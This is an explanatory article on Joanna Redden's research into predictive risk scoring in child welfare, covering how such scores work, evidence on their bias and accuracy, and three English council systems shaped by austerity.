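# Joanna Redden on predictive analytics in child welfare and data justice

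## Redden's work and the tools it examines

Joanna Redden is a communication scholar at Western University in London, Ontario, who studies how governments collect and use data about the people they serve. Some of her work examines predictive analytics in child welfare, which uses data, statistics and machine learning to estimate which children are likely to come to harm. She published two papers on the subject in 2020. One reviews the risks that researchers had found in such tools. The other, written with Lina Dencik and Harry Warne, studies three systems in English local government and the politics and money behind them. Redden argues that the public should decide whether agencies use these tools, and should do so before the agencies commit to a supplier.

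When the papers came out, Redden was a Senior Lecturer at Cardiff University's School of Journalism, Media and Culture. According to an older profile at Western University, she was previously an Assistant Professor at the University of Calgary, and has also worked as a reporter and as a researcher in documentary television and in politics. Her earlier book, *The Mediation of Poverty* (2014), dealt with news, new media and the politics of poverty, a concern that continues in her writing on data. Her current rank is slightly unclear. Her current Western University page, *Joanna Redden*, lists her as Professor in the heading but Associate Professor in the biography. The speaker list for a February 2026 CELCIS webinar, *Can AI improve decision-making and outcomes when it comes to children's care*, also lists her as Associate Professor. A recent promotion would explain the mismatch. She co-founded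 the Data Justice Lab, a research unit started at Cardiff, and now co-directs the Lab and the Starling Centre. Her research programme has three parts: mapping where governments use predictive and automated systems, learning from people whom data systems have harmed, and finding ways for citizens to take part in decisions about these systems.

### From a phone call to a score

Child welfare agencies are state or county departments in the United States and part of local councils in England. When someone phones in a concern about a child, a screener decides whether to investigate. An investigator then judges whether the child is safe and whether the family needs help. In the worst cases, the agency seeks to remove the child from home, and someone must later decide whether the child can return. Any of these decisions can leave a child in danger or put a family through an unnecessary investigation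 or separation.

A risk score is a number or alert that ranks a child or family by estimated risk. Agencies can use one at almost any stage of a case. FREOPP (2026), an American advocacy group that supports the tools, lists hotline screening, investigations, supervisors' reviews, in-home services and foster care oversight. Most places start at the hotline, where a decision affects everything that follows in the case.

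In a hypothetical case, a teacher in an American county phones the hotline about Maya, aged six, who has come to school hungry for several days. The screener types in the names of Maya and her mother, and software searches for matching records. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which has used the best-known of these tools since 2016, the records come from Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), behavioural health services, criminal justice and schools, according to *Predictive analytics in child welfare*, an overview by the consultancy CAI. In Maya's case, the search finds two earlier reports about the family, several years of benefit payments and her mother's treatment for depression.

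These facts go into a model that developers built long before the call. They took many thousands of past referrals, listed what the records contained about each child at the time, and marked what happened next. In a simple model, a computer then finds a weight for each fact so that the weighted sum, converted into a probability, fits the past outcomes as closely as possible. Nobody has a complete record of which children suffered harm, so the developers have to choose an outcome that agencies do record. The Allegheny model predicts removal from home, which is an action by the authorities and only an indirect sign of whether the child was harmed.

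Suppose the model estimates a 15 percent chance that the authorities will remove Maya from her home within two years. A screener may find that figure hard to use, so the software compares it with the estimates for past referrals, sorted into twenty equal groups, and shows a score of 18. The score means that Maya's estimate is higher than those for at least 85 percent of past referrals, not that she is 90 percent likely to come to harm. If the estimate is right, 85 of every 100 children with the same estimate will still be at home two years later.

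A person then has to decide what to do with the score. In Allegheny County, screeners see it only after they have formed their own view, and supervisors can override the county's score thresholds. Maya's screener may have meant to refer the family to a food bank and close the case, but a score of 18 might lead her to send an investigator instead. She also has the teacher's account of the week, while the model in this example had only the family's records.

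In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions to examine how much scores influence them in practice. The workers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own judgement, they explained the difference by saying that the algorithm relied too heavily on history or on particular risk factors and didn't account for context. They seldom changed a decision to match the score, but the transcripts contained no sign of principled resistance to the tool. This is good evidence about what workers say to one another in the setting studied, though workers could behave quite differently where high scores trigger an automatic response.

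A data warehouse is a database that links records about the same people from several public services, without making predictions. If the county had owned only a warehouse, Maya's screener would have seen the two earlier reports and the benefit history on one screen and drawn her own conclusions. With a predictive model, someone has already decided how much each of those facts should count. *Guidance for developing data analytics tools*, UK government advice to councils, makes a similar distinction. A team with moderate skills might use descriptive analytics to see how need has changed over time, while a more expert team might forecast how many care placements it will need, "if subject to robust scrutiny". That forecast predicts a total and doesn't score individual families. A warehouse raises its own privacy and consent problems, and it is often the first step towards a model, because a model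 needs linked records for training.

### The case for the tools

In *Predictive Analytics and Child Welfare*, Redden (2020) sets out the developers' argument before turning to the risks. Developers argue that authorities should use every means they have to prevent harm to a child, and should reach families before a crisis. They also say the tools help social workers manage cases without overriding them, and let underfunded agencies direct their money to the people who need it most.

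Federal officials in the United States have since made a stronger version of this case. They point out that agencies already make predictions, because every screener who closes a referral has made a forecast about a child, usually with the help of a paper checklist. *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), a brief from the federal child welfare agency, the Administration for Children and Families (ACF), describes these manual tools as slow to fill in, open to human error and minimally accurate at prediction. Unaided judgement is also prone to error, especially where staff turnover is high and caseloads are large. A model uses records that the agency already holds, and it treats the same facts in the same way however late in a shift it is used. ACF adds that randomised trials and other comparative studies indicate that predictive tools could make children safer, save workers'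 time and reduce disparities. Announcing a grant programme in May, ACF (2026) also argued that a model can identify low-risk families whom an agency can safely leave alone, and so keep some children out of foster care.

Critics most need to answer the comparison with existing practice. If the alternative to a flawed model is a worse checklist and a tired screener, showing that the model makes mistakes does little to show whether agencies should use it.

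Supporters promise that scores will prevent harm and that they will not take decisions away from people. These promises are in tension, because a score can only prevent harm if somebody does something different because of it, and the workers in Wildeman's transcripts mostly did not. Acting on a score does not guarantee less harm either. The Florida nonprofit Eckerd Kids built a tool for investigations already under way, in which a high-risk flag brought in specialist reviewers to coach the investigator. CAI reports that a multi-year evaluation, published in 2022, found no statistically significant drop in later severe maltreatment among the flagged children. (The evaluators thought that maltreatment up to a year later might be too remote an outcome for a process meant to improve investigations.) "Decision support" can therefore mean anything from a score that staff ignore to one that starts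 a new procedure, and a tool's benefits and dangers both depend on where it falls in that range.

Two of the leading developers are Rhema Vaithianathan, a health economist who directs the Centre for Social Data Analytics at Auckland University of Technology, and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, a professor at the University of North Carolina who co-directs the Children's Data Network. They led the team that built the Allegheny tool. *Improving Child Welfare Practice Through Predictive Risk Modeling* (Vaithianathan, Cuccaro-Alamin and Putnam-Hornstein, 2023) describes lessons from the field. On 10 February 2026, Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein shared a panel with Redden in the *Emerging Insights Series*, webinars run by CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care and protection. In their reading list, the organisers paired an article on using machine learning in child protection decisions with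 Redden's co-written study of cancelled systems.

### What the two papers rest on

Redden's paper in the *Canadian Journal of Communication* is a literature review. She groups the concerns she found under transparency, bias, accuracy, stigma and the limits of the data. Her evidence comes mainly from other people's investigations, including studies of tools in Allegheny County, Los Angeles and New Zealand, so each claim is only as strong as the study behind it. She does not describe how she searched for studies or which ones she left out, so readers cannot tell how typical the examples are. She states that the review is meant to highlight risks. It is useful as a list of things that can go wrong, but it cannot show how often they do or whether the benefits outweigh them.

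The paper in *Policy Studies* presents evidence that its authors gathered themselves. It grew out of a larger project on the scoring of citizens in British public services, which the Open Society Foundations paid for. Dencik, Hintz, Redden and Warne reported the project's results in *Data Scores as Governance* (2018). The team built six case studies using desk research, freedom of information requests, workshops, interviews with civil society groups and with the officials who ran the systems, and software that searched for mentions of data analytics in government.

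The six systems did very different things. Camden, in London, combined records into a "single view of the citizen" and used it to detect fraud. Kent analysed linked data for public health. Manchester had a database through which caseworkers shared information and traced networks of people. Bristol was developing a system to predict the risk of child exploitation, and Hackney was working with two companies, Xantura and EY, to identify children and families who might need help. Avon and Somerset Police mapped crime and assessed the risk that offenders posed. Some of these systems produced no scores, and in others a "score" might only be an estimate of how likely two records were to belong to the same person. Describing the project as a survey of predictive tools would therefore overstate how much prediction was involved.

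The project's strength is that officials explained in their own words what they had bought or built, and why. Its obvious gap is evidence about families. The researchers spoke to organisations that work with families, which helps somewhat, but they did not follow what happened to families after a system flagged them or test whether children became safer. Redden concedes part of this in the review, writing that too little is known about how social workers use the scores.

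### Data justice

The review's subtitle is "Toward data justice", but the phrase hardly appears in the text outside the name of the Lab. Redden comes closest to developing it near the end, where she remarks that solutions have to be more than technical and must connect with efforts to advance social justice. In *Data justice*, a handbook chapter published in 2025, she describes the term as a concept, a framework and a practice for studying how datafication affects social justice, and above all the balance of power. Datafication means turning people's lives, and their dealings with the state, into data that organisations can store, link and analyse.

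Redden thinks the two more familiar tests of a data system, whether it protects privacy and whether it is accurate, are too narrow. In Maya's case, a privacy lawyer would want to know whether the county may lawfully use the mother's health records, and a statistician whether 15 percent is a good estimate. Someone working from data justice would also ask why the county holds so much data about families on benefits and so little about families who pay for private care, who gains from the system, whether the mother can challenge it, and whether the county should have built it at all. Redden borrows from several traditions, taking from Linnet Taylor the idea that people should be able to opt out of data collection, from Richard Heeks a concern with who holds power and who profits, and from the Indigenous data sovereignty movement peoples' claim to own the data about themselves and their lands.

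Redden acknowledges that data justice has no predefined end goal or fixed set of practices. This means people can apply it to hiring, policing and child welfare, but it gives them only questions to ask about a tool, not a standard the tool must meet. Two people could both accept data justice and still disagree about whether Allegheny County should keep its tool, and a developer might fairly ask what evidence would ever count in a tool's favour.

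### How widely agencies use the tools in 2026

Predictive tools are still the exception in the United States, but the federal government is now paying for more of them. Most agencies use manual tools, according to ACF's March brief, and StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions* reports that only a handful have adopted predictive ones. ACF's *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026) offered $6 million over three years for ten projects intended as a "proving ground" for national use. Twenty jurisdictions applied. In August ACF awarded roughly $600,000 each to Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation, with work due to begin on 30 September. Any other state can already claim back half of certain costs from a separate,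 uncapped federal fund.

Some of the projects go well beyond the hotline. Nebraska DHHS's *Nebraska Selected for Federal Grant to Advance Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare* describes a platform to inform decisions about intervention, placement and reunification. The federal notice requires agencies to monitor their models, review their risk thresholds, and involve families and communities in design and oversight. By then, however, an agency has already committed to building a model, which is the decision Redden wants the public to make. The notice also bars recipients, as far as the law allows, from spending the money on diversity, equity and inclusion activities, including related research, which could make it harder to fund studies of racial disparity in the scores.

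Nobody seems to have a reliable count of the English councils using predictive analytics in child welfare. Redden's review named five that were trying or using it: Thurrock, Newham, Tower Hamlets, Hackney and Bristol. A more recent survey, cited in CYP Now's *Councils use artificial intelligence to improve children's services efficiency*, found that about a third of councils were using AI in children's services, but that includes every kind of AI, even software that helps with paperwork. The industry body techUK considers the field early and exploratory. In March, the Department for Education opened a call for evidence, *AI & technology in children’s social care* (2026), in which officials admitted they had "limited information" on what councils were doing. The department's guidance, *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), followed on 20 November and is non-statutory. Dencik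 and colleagues complained in 2018 that there was no systematic information about where British public bodies were using data systems, and for children's services that is still largely true.

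## Five risks of predicting harm to children

The first of the five risks in Redden's 2020 review is lack of transparency, which includes the lack of information about who uses these tools. The risks overlap a good deal. For example, a family can't contest a false alarm it never hears about, and patchy records cause both bias and error.

### Lack of transparency

A supplier may treat its model as a trade secret, as Xantura did in Hackney. Even an open model may have been revised so many times by so many people that specialists struggle to analyse it, and social workers rarely have the training to try. Redden adds that many people assume a computer's output is neutral and so see no reason to question it.

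The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since May 2018, offers a partial remedy by letting people request an explanation of how an automated system makes decisions about them. Redden objects that a mother who doesn't know the council has scored her will not ask for one. If she finds out, she has to challenge a far more powerful agency, possibly while it is investigating her. The regulation's rules on automated decisions also apply mainly to decisions made without human involvement, so they may not cover a score that a social worker reads before deciding.

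*Red flags! Parents’ Perspectives on data led policy and practice* (2026) reports a survey of 843 parents across the UK, which suggests that many are in this position. Only 53 percent knew that agencies could combine records from different sources to learn more about a family. The researchers also interviewed 23 parents who had used family services or been through an investigation. Five had formally requested their records. All five described obstruction or refusal, and none obtained the full file.

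Developers can fairly reply that predictive models need not be secret. Allegheny County released the list of variables in its model, but Eubanks (2018), whose book *Automating Inequality* examines the tool, complained that the county and its contractors had refused to release the weights. Without them, an outsider could not tell whether a variable raised or lowered a score. By September 2020, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2020) was offering the weights on request. At CELCIS's *Emerging Insights* webinar, Putnam-Hornstein argued that models can make the use of linked records more transparent, because otherwise a worker may receive a parent's criminal record with no guidance on how much it should count. She has a point, since an agency cannot publish the weight a screener gives each record when using their own judgment.

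However, published weights help researchers more than families. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), only call screeners and their supervisors could see a family's score. The county could disclose everything about its model without Maya's mother knowing that her score was 18.

### Bias

Bias can enter the data before anyone builds a model. Suppose two mothers drink heavily. One sees a publicly funded counsellor and lives in an area where teachers and police are quick to phone the hotline. The other pays a private clinic, and nobody phones. Only the first mother has a record, so the model can't take the second mother's drinking into account. When developers fit a model to past cases, it may give higher scores to families with earlier reports or a history of using public services, because these help predict which children the authorities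 will remove. The first mother then gets a higher score the next time someone reports her, and a screener is more likely to send an investigator. The investigation goes on file and can raise her score again.

Allegheny County's description of its tool supports part of this account. The model counted earlier allegations whether or not investigators had substantiated them, because both helped predict what happened next. The model could use an unfounded report for at least a year and 120 days, until state rules required its removal. The strength of the feedback depends on how closely screeners follow the scores, and the workers in Wildeman's transcripts did not follow them closely.

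Eubanks found that a quarter of the variables in the Allegheny model measured poverty directly. Redden thinks this matters more because three-quarters of American child abuse investigations concern neglect, a subjective category that is easy to confuse with poverty. In her reply to the county, Eubanks also quoted Erin Dalton, the official in charge of its data analysis: "We definitely oversample the poor."

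The county said that Eubanks's work contained "numerous inaccuracies". It also said that for 45 percent of families, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score than similar families without benefits would get. Eubanks replied that benefits must then raise the score for the other 55 percent. That doesn't quite follow, since benefits might have no effect on some families' scores. Her count of variables has a weakness too, because a quarter of the variables need not carry a quarter of the weight. But the county's figure compares families who are already in its records, so it doesn't address her main complaint, which is about the families who pay for help privately and leave no records.

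Leaving race out of the model did not make the scores equal either. Up to the end of 2017, 47 percent of Black children and 39 percent of white children received scores of 15 or above. The county attributed the gap to other variables associated with race, such as criminal justice history. *How Policy Hidden in an Algorithm is Threatening Families*, a later analysis by the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, reports that the tool could also rate households with disabled residents as higher risk. It also found that a different design might have discriminated less with no meaningful loss of accuracy. If that is right, some of the bias came from the developers' choices and was not an unavoidable result of using old records.

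Redden's other case is a New Zealand model whose lead researcher was Vaithianathan. Philip Gillingham and Timothy Graham studied it in 2017 and found that the variables with the most weight were proxies for poverty. One was how long a parent had spent on benefits, which the developers could include because they had trained the model on the public assistance database. In 2015, The Chronicle of Social Change's *Uncharted Waters* described the country as close to launching a hotline tool nationwide, amid fears that it would single out Māori families, who were already over-represented in the child welfare system. The government commissioned more research and then decided not to use the model. This shows that officials took the concerns seriously, but because the tool was never used, nobody knows how it would have affected families.

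The American evidence on missing records applies only partly to Britain. Most British families use the National Health Service, so British health records should be less skewed towards the poor than Medicaid records are. Benefit, housing and social care records are skewed in much the same way in both countries.

### Whether scores can correct workers' bias

Developers accept that the records are biased, but reply that workers are biased too and that a score can help workers better identify low-risk families. The most detailed evidence comes from *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), which reports on a randomised trial in a large, mostly white Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about six workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For randomly chosen households, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20, and for the others the software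 withheld it. A household stayed in the same group if someone reported it again. The trial covered 4,681 children, and teams consulted the score in at least 73 percent of the decisions where they had access to it.

Like the Allegheny model, the Colorado model predicted removal from home, using past records but not the new allegation. Grimon and Mills measured harm with hospital records, which the developers had not had. Children whose teams had access to scores later averaged about 0.15 hospital visits for injuries, compared with 0.21 for the other children, a reduction of 29 percent. The margin of error is wide, from a reduction of roughly 6 percent to one of about 51 percent. The hospital results cover only the 3,431 children referred in the first year. Grimon and Mills had not planned this restriction in advance, but they found similar results in the full sample.

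Teams with scores did not investigate more families overall, or more of the children with high scores. Grimon and Mills think the score gave workers a quick summary of the family's past, so they could concentrate on what the caller had just reported. This would explain how a model trained to predict removals could improve decisions even if past removals were biased.

The results on race are striking but come from few children. Teams that could not see the scores were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-median scores than other children at a similar level of risk. When teams could see the scores, they investigated the two groups at comparable rates. Only 170 of the children were Black, and one comparison group had just 23 children, so the true effect could be much smaller. The drop in the overall racial gap was not statistically significant. The trial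 was also part of a research programme that Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein lead, and Vaithianathan's centre built the tool. However, Grimon and Mills work at other universities and registered their plans beforehand.

At the CELCIS webinar, Vaithianathan said that independent randomised trials of the team's tools had consistently found smaller racial disparities. The published evidence is a little weaker. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a trial with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, which found no evidence that scores widened the disparities but did not show that they narrowed them. In Allegheny County, a before-and-after evaluation by Stanford University found a narrower gap in the share of children with open cases, largely because workers opened more cases on white children. Whether this was an improvement depends on whether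 those families needed the attention.

On the panel, Redden agreed that humans can be biased, but said that agencies adopt these systems partly to work faster, and that a faster system can also speed up discrimination. She said this had happened in policing and fraud detection. She also worried about compounding effects. The same family may now encounter automated systems when a parent applies for a job, claims a benefit or sees a doctor, and research in each of these areas has found that marginalised groups fare worse. Assessing one tool on its own would miss the combined effect.

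The Colorado results count against the first argument, at least for that county, because the number of investigations did not rise. They don't test the second, because a trial that randomises one decision in one agency can't detect harm that builds up across several. Redden is right that assessments should look for this harm. But she did not cite a study that had followed families through all these systems and measured the combined effect, so the harm is plausible but its size is not yet known.

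### Accuracy and false alarms

Redden quotes a finding by Christopher Church and Amanda Fairchild (2017) that a Los Angeles model "produced a false alarm 96 percent of the time". This is a share of the reports the model flagged, not of all the reports it scored. The software company SAS built the model, called Project AURA, for the county. SAS looked at children who had died, nearly died or been severely injured in 2011 and 2012, examined the previous six months of their records, and produced a risk score from 1 to 1,000. It then tested the model on reports from 2013. According to the Chronicle, about 4,000 reports scored 900 or more. In 171 of them, a child died, nearly died or was severely injured within six months. The other 3,829 were false alarms.

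Those 171 made up 76 percent of all such events, so SAS could present the same test as a success. The county received about 220,000 reports in 2014. If the 2013 total was similar, the model wrongly flagged less than 2 percent of the reports that were not followed by such an event. That is the false positive rate, while 96 percent is the share of flags that were false alarms, and both figures are correct.

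Redden describes AURA as a model "used in" children's services, but the county never used it on live cases, as Wexler, a firm opponent of such tools, acknowledges in *LA County Nixes Alarmingly Unreliable “Predictive Analytics” Foster Care Scheme*. The county later dropped the project. The 3,829 families were therefore false positives in a test, and no investigator visited them because of AURA.

An invented example shows why a fairly good model can produce so many false alarms. Of 10,000 children, 100 will come to serious harm. A model flags 80 of those 100, but it also flags 8 percent of the other 9,900, which is 792 children. So 792 of the 872 flags, or 91 percent, are false. The model wrongly flags only a small fraction of the unharmed children, but they outnumber the harmed children 99 to 1. The table shows results for the same model at different rates of harm.

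| Children harmed, out of 10,000 | Correct flags | False flags | False-alarm share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 792 | 91% |
| 500 | 400 | 760 | 66% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 720 | 47% |

If only 100 children come to harm, developers would have to cut the false positive rate from 8 percent to about 0.8 percent to bring the share of flags that are false alarms down to half. Doing that without missing more of the harmed children would take a far better model. Agencies could instead raise the threshold for a flag, but they would then miss more than the 20 harmed children this model already misses.

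The usual measure of accuracy doesn't show any of this. Allegheny County reported that its first model was 70 percent accurate, measured by "area under the curve". This means that in a randomly chosen pair of children, one whom the authorities later removed from home and one whom they did not, the removed child has the higher score about 70 percent of the time. It does not mean that 70 percent of the flags are right.

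The flags can still be useful even though 91 percent of them are false alarms. Picking 872 of the 10,000 children at random would find about nine of those who will come to harm, while the model finds 80. Whether that is worth 792 false alarms depends on what a flag triggers. If a supervisor spends an extra half hour on each file, the false alarms take up about 400 hours of work. If an investigator visits each home, 792 families go through a frightening experience for nothing. If a flag counts as grounds for removal, the tool is indefensible.

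Redden worries that mild responses to risk scores will become more severe. She cites American research in which agencies feared that caseworkers would place children in care as a precaution if they had little training in reading scores and few services to offer. Wexler expects any limits on the use of scores to be abandoned the first time a high-scoring child dies. The two trials had different results. Colorado's teams did not step up investigations of high-scoring children. In Northampton County, where supervisors saw the scores but were free to ignore them, Baron and colleagues found that the scores led to more foster placements among the children at highest predicted risk. They also found fewer later reports of maltreatment among these children. The placements may have protected them, but people also have less reason to report a home once a child has been moved out of it.

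Unaided screeners raise false alarms too. Before Allegheny County introduced its model, staff investigated 48 percent of the cases that the model would have rated lowest risk, and only 1 percent of those referrals led to a placement within two years. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* summarises an ethical review by Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, who concluded that it would be ethically problematic not to use the most accurate method available. This is a good argument for preferring a model to a worse way of making the same decision, but it doesn't justify using a model to create a new kind of intervention, where the alternative is to leave the family alone.

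### Stigma

A mistaken risk label can affect people after the decision it was meant to inform. Redden's evidence for this comes from criminal justice. She cites Amnesty International's 2018 research on the Gangs Matrix, a London police database of suspected gang members, which described how secret labels could follow young people into school, housing and the search for work. She also cites studies of young offenders labelled "high risk" and of people with digital criminal records. The comparison with child welfare is strongest where agencies share alerts. It is weaker for Allegheny County, where in 2019 neither investigators nor the courts could see the score, and a new report produced a new score. The county admitted that it would wrongly stigmatise some families, but expected to do so less often than before because its decisions would be more accurate.

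*Red flags!* offers evidence from family services themselves, where the lasting label is usually an entry in a record. One mother, Lenna, had her daughter in local authority care for 18 months before a series of professional failings came to light. She said the original allegation is still on file, so a nurse who looks up the family sees "red flags" and not the report that cleared things up. Other parents could not get errors corrected even when the agency had acknowledged them.

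Five interviewees, all mothers, had avoided a service because they expected it to share and misread their information. Two had avoided going to hospital, and another had gone without mental health care. In the survey, fewer than 35 percent of parents were confident that they would not avoid a service that linked data about their family. The survey measures what parents think they might do, and the interviewees had answered advertisements, so they probably include more people with bad experiences than a random sample would. The study therefore doesn't show how common avoidance is. It also deals mainly with linked records, and most of what these mothers feared could happen in a council that has a data warehouse but no predictive model.

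### Limits of the data

If frightened parents stay away from services, records that are already incomplete become a poorer guide to who needs help. Gillingham and Graham argue that social workers' information systems have replaced narrative accounts of a family's circumstances with short coded entries, which are easier to process but carry less meaning. Diane, one of the parents in *Red flags!*, faced a formal child protection investigation after her file showed missed medical appointments. The hospital had cancelled the appointments, but nobody had recorded that.

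Records also contain more about what goes wrong in families than about what helps them. Redden points out that records don't capture the benefits of an after-school club or of Sure Start, the British programme of support for families with young children, or the damage when a government cuts these services. At the webinar, she said that social workers in one local authority had complained that a predictive tool did not help them build on a family's strengths. In an early survey, call screeners in Allegheny County similarly criticised the score for leaving out expected improvement, such as when a family was already getting help that worked.

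Vaithianathan replies that written notes also have serious faults. For example, one worker may see signs of drug use in a home, and the next may report none. She also argues that people given too much information rely on a few favourite facts, so a short summary can lead to better decisions than a full file. The Colorado trial somewhat supports her argument, since the teams had both the score and the caller's account and seem to have made better use of each by having them together.

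Redden's last objection is that correlation can hide causes, which better notes would not fix. A model may correctly find that children whose parents spend years on benefits are more likely to enter care. This might be because poverty makes it hard to feed and house a child, because an illness causes both the poverty and the neglect, or because officials watch these families more closely. Each explanation calls for a different response, but the score is the same. Redden fears that agencies will treat a shortage of money or services as a defect in the parent. When Maya comes to school hungry, the screener cannot tell from her score of 18 whether her mother should be investigated or needs help getting food.

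## The politics and economics behind three English systems

In *Datafied child welfare services*, Redden, Dencik and Warne (2020) compare systems in Bristol, Hackney and Manchester and ask why each council wanted one. The paper, Redden's second of 2020, also returns to her fear that agencies will blame parents for being short of money.

Redden and her colleagues use the geographer Rob Kitchin's idea of a data assemblage, which means a data system together with the ideas, money, laws, organisations and people that shape it. Kitchin lists eleven kinds of things to examine, from ways of thinking and government policy to databases and the habits of staff. An accuracy test only compares a model's predictions with what later happened to the children. Suppose two councils use equally accurate models, but one council wrote its own and the other rents one from a company that keeps the variables secret.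 A mother who wants to know why the council has an alert on her family could get an answer only from the first council, and an accuracy test would not show this difference.

One weakness of the framework is that money, laws and office habits shape every public service, so it is no surprise that a data system, like a paper checklist, is not neutral. The framework also does not show which influence mattered most. Its value depends on what the researchers learned about each council.

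For this paper, the researchers used the larger project's interviews with five managers and developers of the three systems and ten members of civil society organisations, along with its 423 freedom of information requests and the documents its software collected. Five interviews is a small number for three systems, but managers can explain well why they wanted a tool. The researchers interviewed no families and could not get the access they needed to study the systems in use, so their main finding about the impact of the two predictive systems is that evidence was missing. A Hackney developer said councils lacked the baseline figures needed to measure any change, and Bristol's developer said, "we can't control what people do off the back of" the system.

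### How the systems differed

| | Bristol | Hackney | Manchester |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Integrated Analytical Hub | Early Help Profiling System | Research & Intelligence Database |
| Builder | Council and police staff | Xantura, a private company | IBM, with changes by the council |
| Records joined | 35 datasets on 54,000 families | Social care, school, youth offending and other records | 16 datasets |
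| Prediction | Risk scores for young people | Alerts when a family's risk passed a threshold | None about individual families |
| Consent | Not sought | Not sought | Sought, with exceptions |

Bristol's managers built their own system to have "complete control over everything". They also wanted a system that staff could understand and that would cost little to maintain. Bristol City Council describes a sexual exploitation score with two parts. One added up known warning signs in police data, such as a child going missing. The other was a predictive model that searched the wider database for children who resembled those whom key workers had already identified as exploited. Safeguarding staff and a specialist police team saw the combined score.

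The police had a larger role in this system than the term "in-house" suggests, and their involvement later caused serious trouble. The council and the police jointly funded the team, according to *Predictive analytics*, part of the national inquiry into child sexual abuse (IICSA). Wilding and Burgess report in *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted* that a police data scientist led the work on the models.

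Hackney paid Xantura to analyse its records, with extra money from London Councils and the consultancy EY. Xantura received the data without names, and staff learned who a family was only if the model produced an alert. Community Care, a magazine for social workers, reported in 2018 that the system was producing a list of 10 to 20 families each month.

Manchester bought an off-the-shelf IBM product in 2012 and adapted it without IBM's help. The system let caseworkers look back over five years of records and see a diagram of the links between people. Previously, they had to phone other agencies for this information.

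All three councils argued that their duty to protect children entitled them to use the data. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a public body can use personal data without consent if it needs the data for its public tasks, though extra conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records. Manchester asked for consent anyway, as good practice. Hackney posted a general privacy notice online and offered no way to opt out. It argued that telling families directly could harm its work with them and Xantura's commercial interests.

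Bristol did not ask parents for consent either. Gary Davies, a former police chief superintendent who led the project, told Wilding and Burgess that asking would create "a false illusion", because agencies have to keep the records whatever parents say. He has a point about consent, but this is no reason not to tell people. The council later added an opt-out to its council tax letters. In 2021, reviewers from the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation remarked of the project that "legality is not the same as legitimacy".

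Parents who suspect that a council holds data about their child can ask to see it, but the council may not show it to them. The Bristol Cable's *Surveillance isn’t safeguarding* (2026) describes a mother, Naila, whose 14-year-old son was assaulted outside his school. The police referred him to social services as at risk of exploitation, and Naila asked the council what it held on him. The council wanted the boy to send a letter of consent from his own school email account. It eventually released some information about the incident, but nothing about what its databases contained.

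Redden and her co-authors obtained the most documents about Bristol's and Manchester's systems. Hackney refused to release its data sharing agreements and, at Xantura's request, kept the list of datasets secret until the company relented. According to The Bristol Cable (2021), the campaign group Big Brother Watch also learned more about Bristol's model because the council was much more open than councils with privately developed systems. This suggests that private supply makes secrecy more likely, but Manchester bought its system from IBM and was fairly open. IBM's product matched records and did not score anyone, so there was less to hide.

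### The argument about austerity

In 2010 the British government began a programme of spending cuts known as austerity. Redden and colleagues argue that the three systems grew out of austerity and reinforce the thinking behind it, which favours a smaller state and holds individuals responsible for social problems. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Budget cuts push councils to concentrate help on the families who need it most.
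2. The Troubled Families Programme pays councils to find these families, using criteria about the family itself.
3. Systems built for this purpose record what is wrong in families and leave out the wider causes.
4. Councils therefore turn from preventing the causes of harm to pre-empting individual cases.

There is good evidence that cuts mattered. Spending on children's services in England fell by 20 percent in real terms over ten years, and interviewees in all three councils stressed the pressure they were under. A Bristol manager said "we've got far too much traffic coming through" and hoped that better decisions would make the money go further. In Hackney, Steve Liddicott, a senior manager in children's services, spoke openly about the savings. Hackney Citizen's *Hackney Council pays £360k to data firm whose software profiles troubled families* quotes him as saying that a child in care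 costs about £50,000 a year, so the council would save a lot by keeping even a few children out of care.

There were reasons besides cuts to want such a system. Putnam-Hornstein told the CELCIS webinar that a child's death had prompted the work on the current Los Angeles tool. In Britain, too, the University of Bristol's *The (problematic) rise of predictive analytics in children’s social care* lists reviews of child deaths beside budget pressure as a reason why councils turned to these tools. The push to share records is also older than austerity. Redden and her co-authors describe a national database of all children, ContactPoint, that followed inquiries into child abuse in the early 2000s, and *The problematic rise of predictive analytics in child welfare* (2025) begins its history in 1998. Councils would probably have linked more records even if their budgets had held up. Austerity is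 a better explanation for their hope that the data would help them ration support.

Cuts can also defeat the purpose of finding families earlier. The Ministry of Justice is now working on analytics to identify children at risk of offending. In the ministry's *Preventative analytics for youth justice* (2026), some members of its advisory panel warned that identifying concerns about a child does not mean anyone has the capacity to act on them.

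The Troubled Families Programme began in 2012, partly in response to the riots in England the year before, which the government blamed on poor parenting. It had £448 million for its first phase, which ran until 2015, and £920 million for a second phase that aimed to help 400,000 families by 2020. In the second phase, a family had to meet two of six criteria:

- crime or anti-social behaviour
- children missing school
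- children who needed help or had a child protection plan
- worklessness or the risk of financial exclusion
- domestic violence and abuse
- a range of health problems

If Maya had lived in England, her mother's depression and years on benefits might have qualified her family for the programme. To claim the £1,000 offered for each family referred, however, a council had to connect health and benefit records, which different organisations usually hold. Manchester bought its software as part of the programme, and Bristol first built its data warehouse in response to it. Hackney Citizen found that Xantura was advertising its tools as a way to maximise a council's income from the programme.

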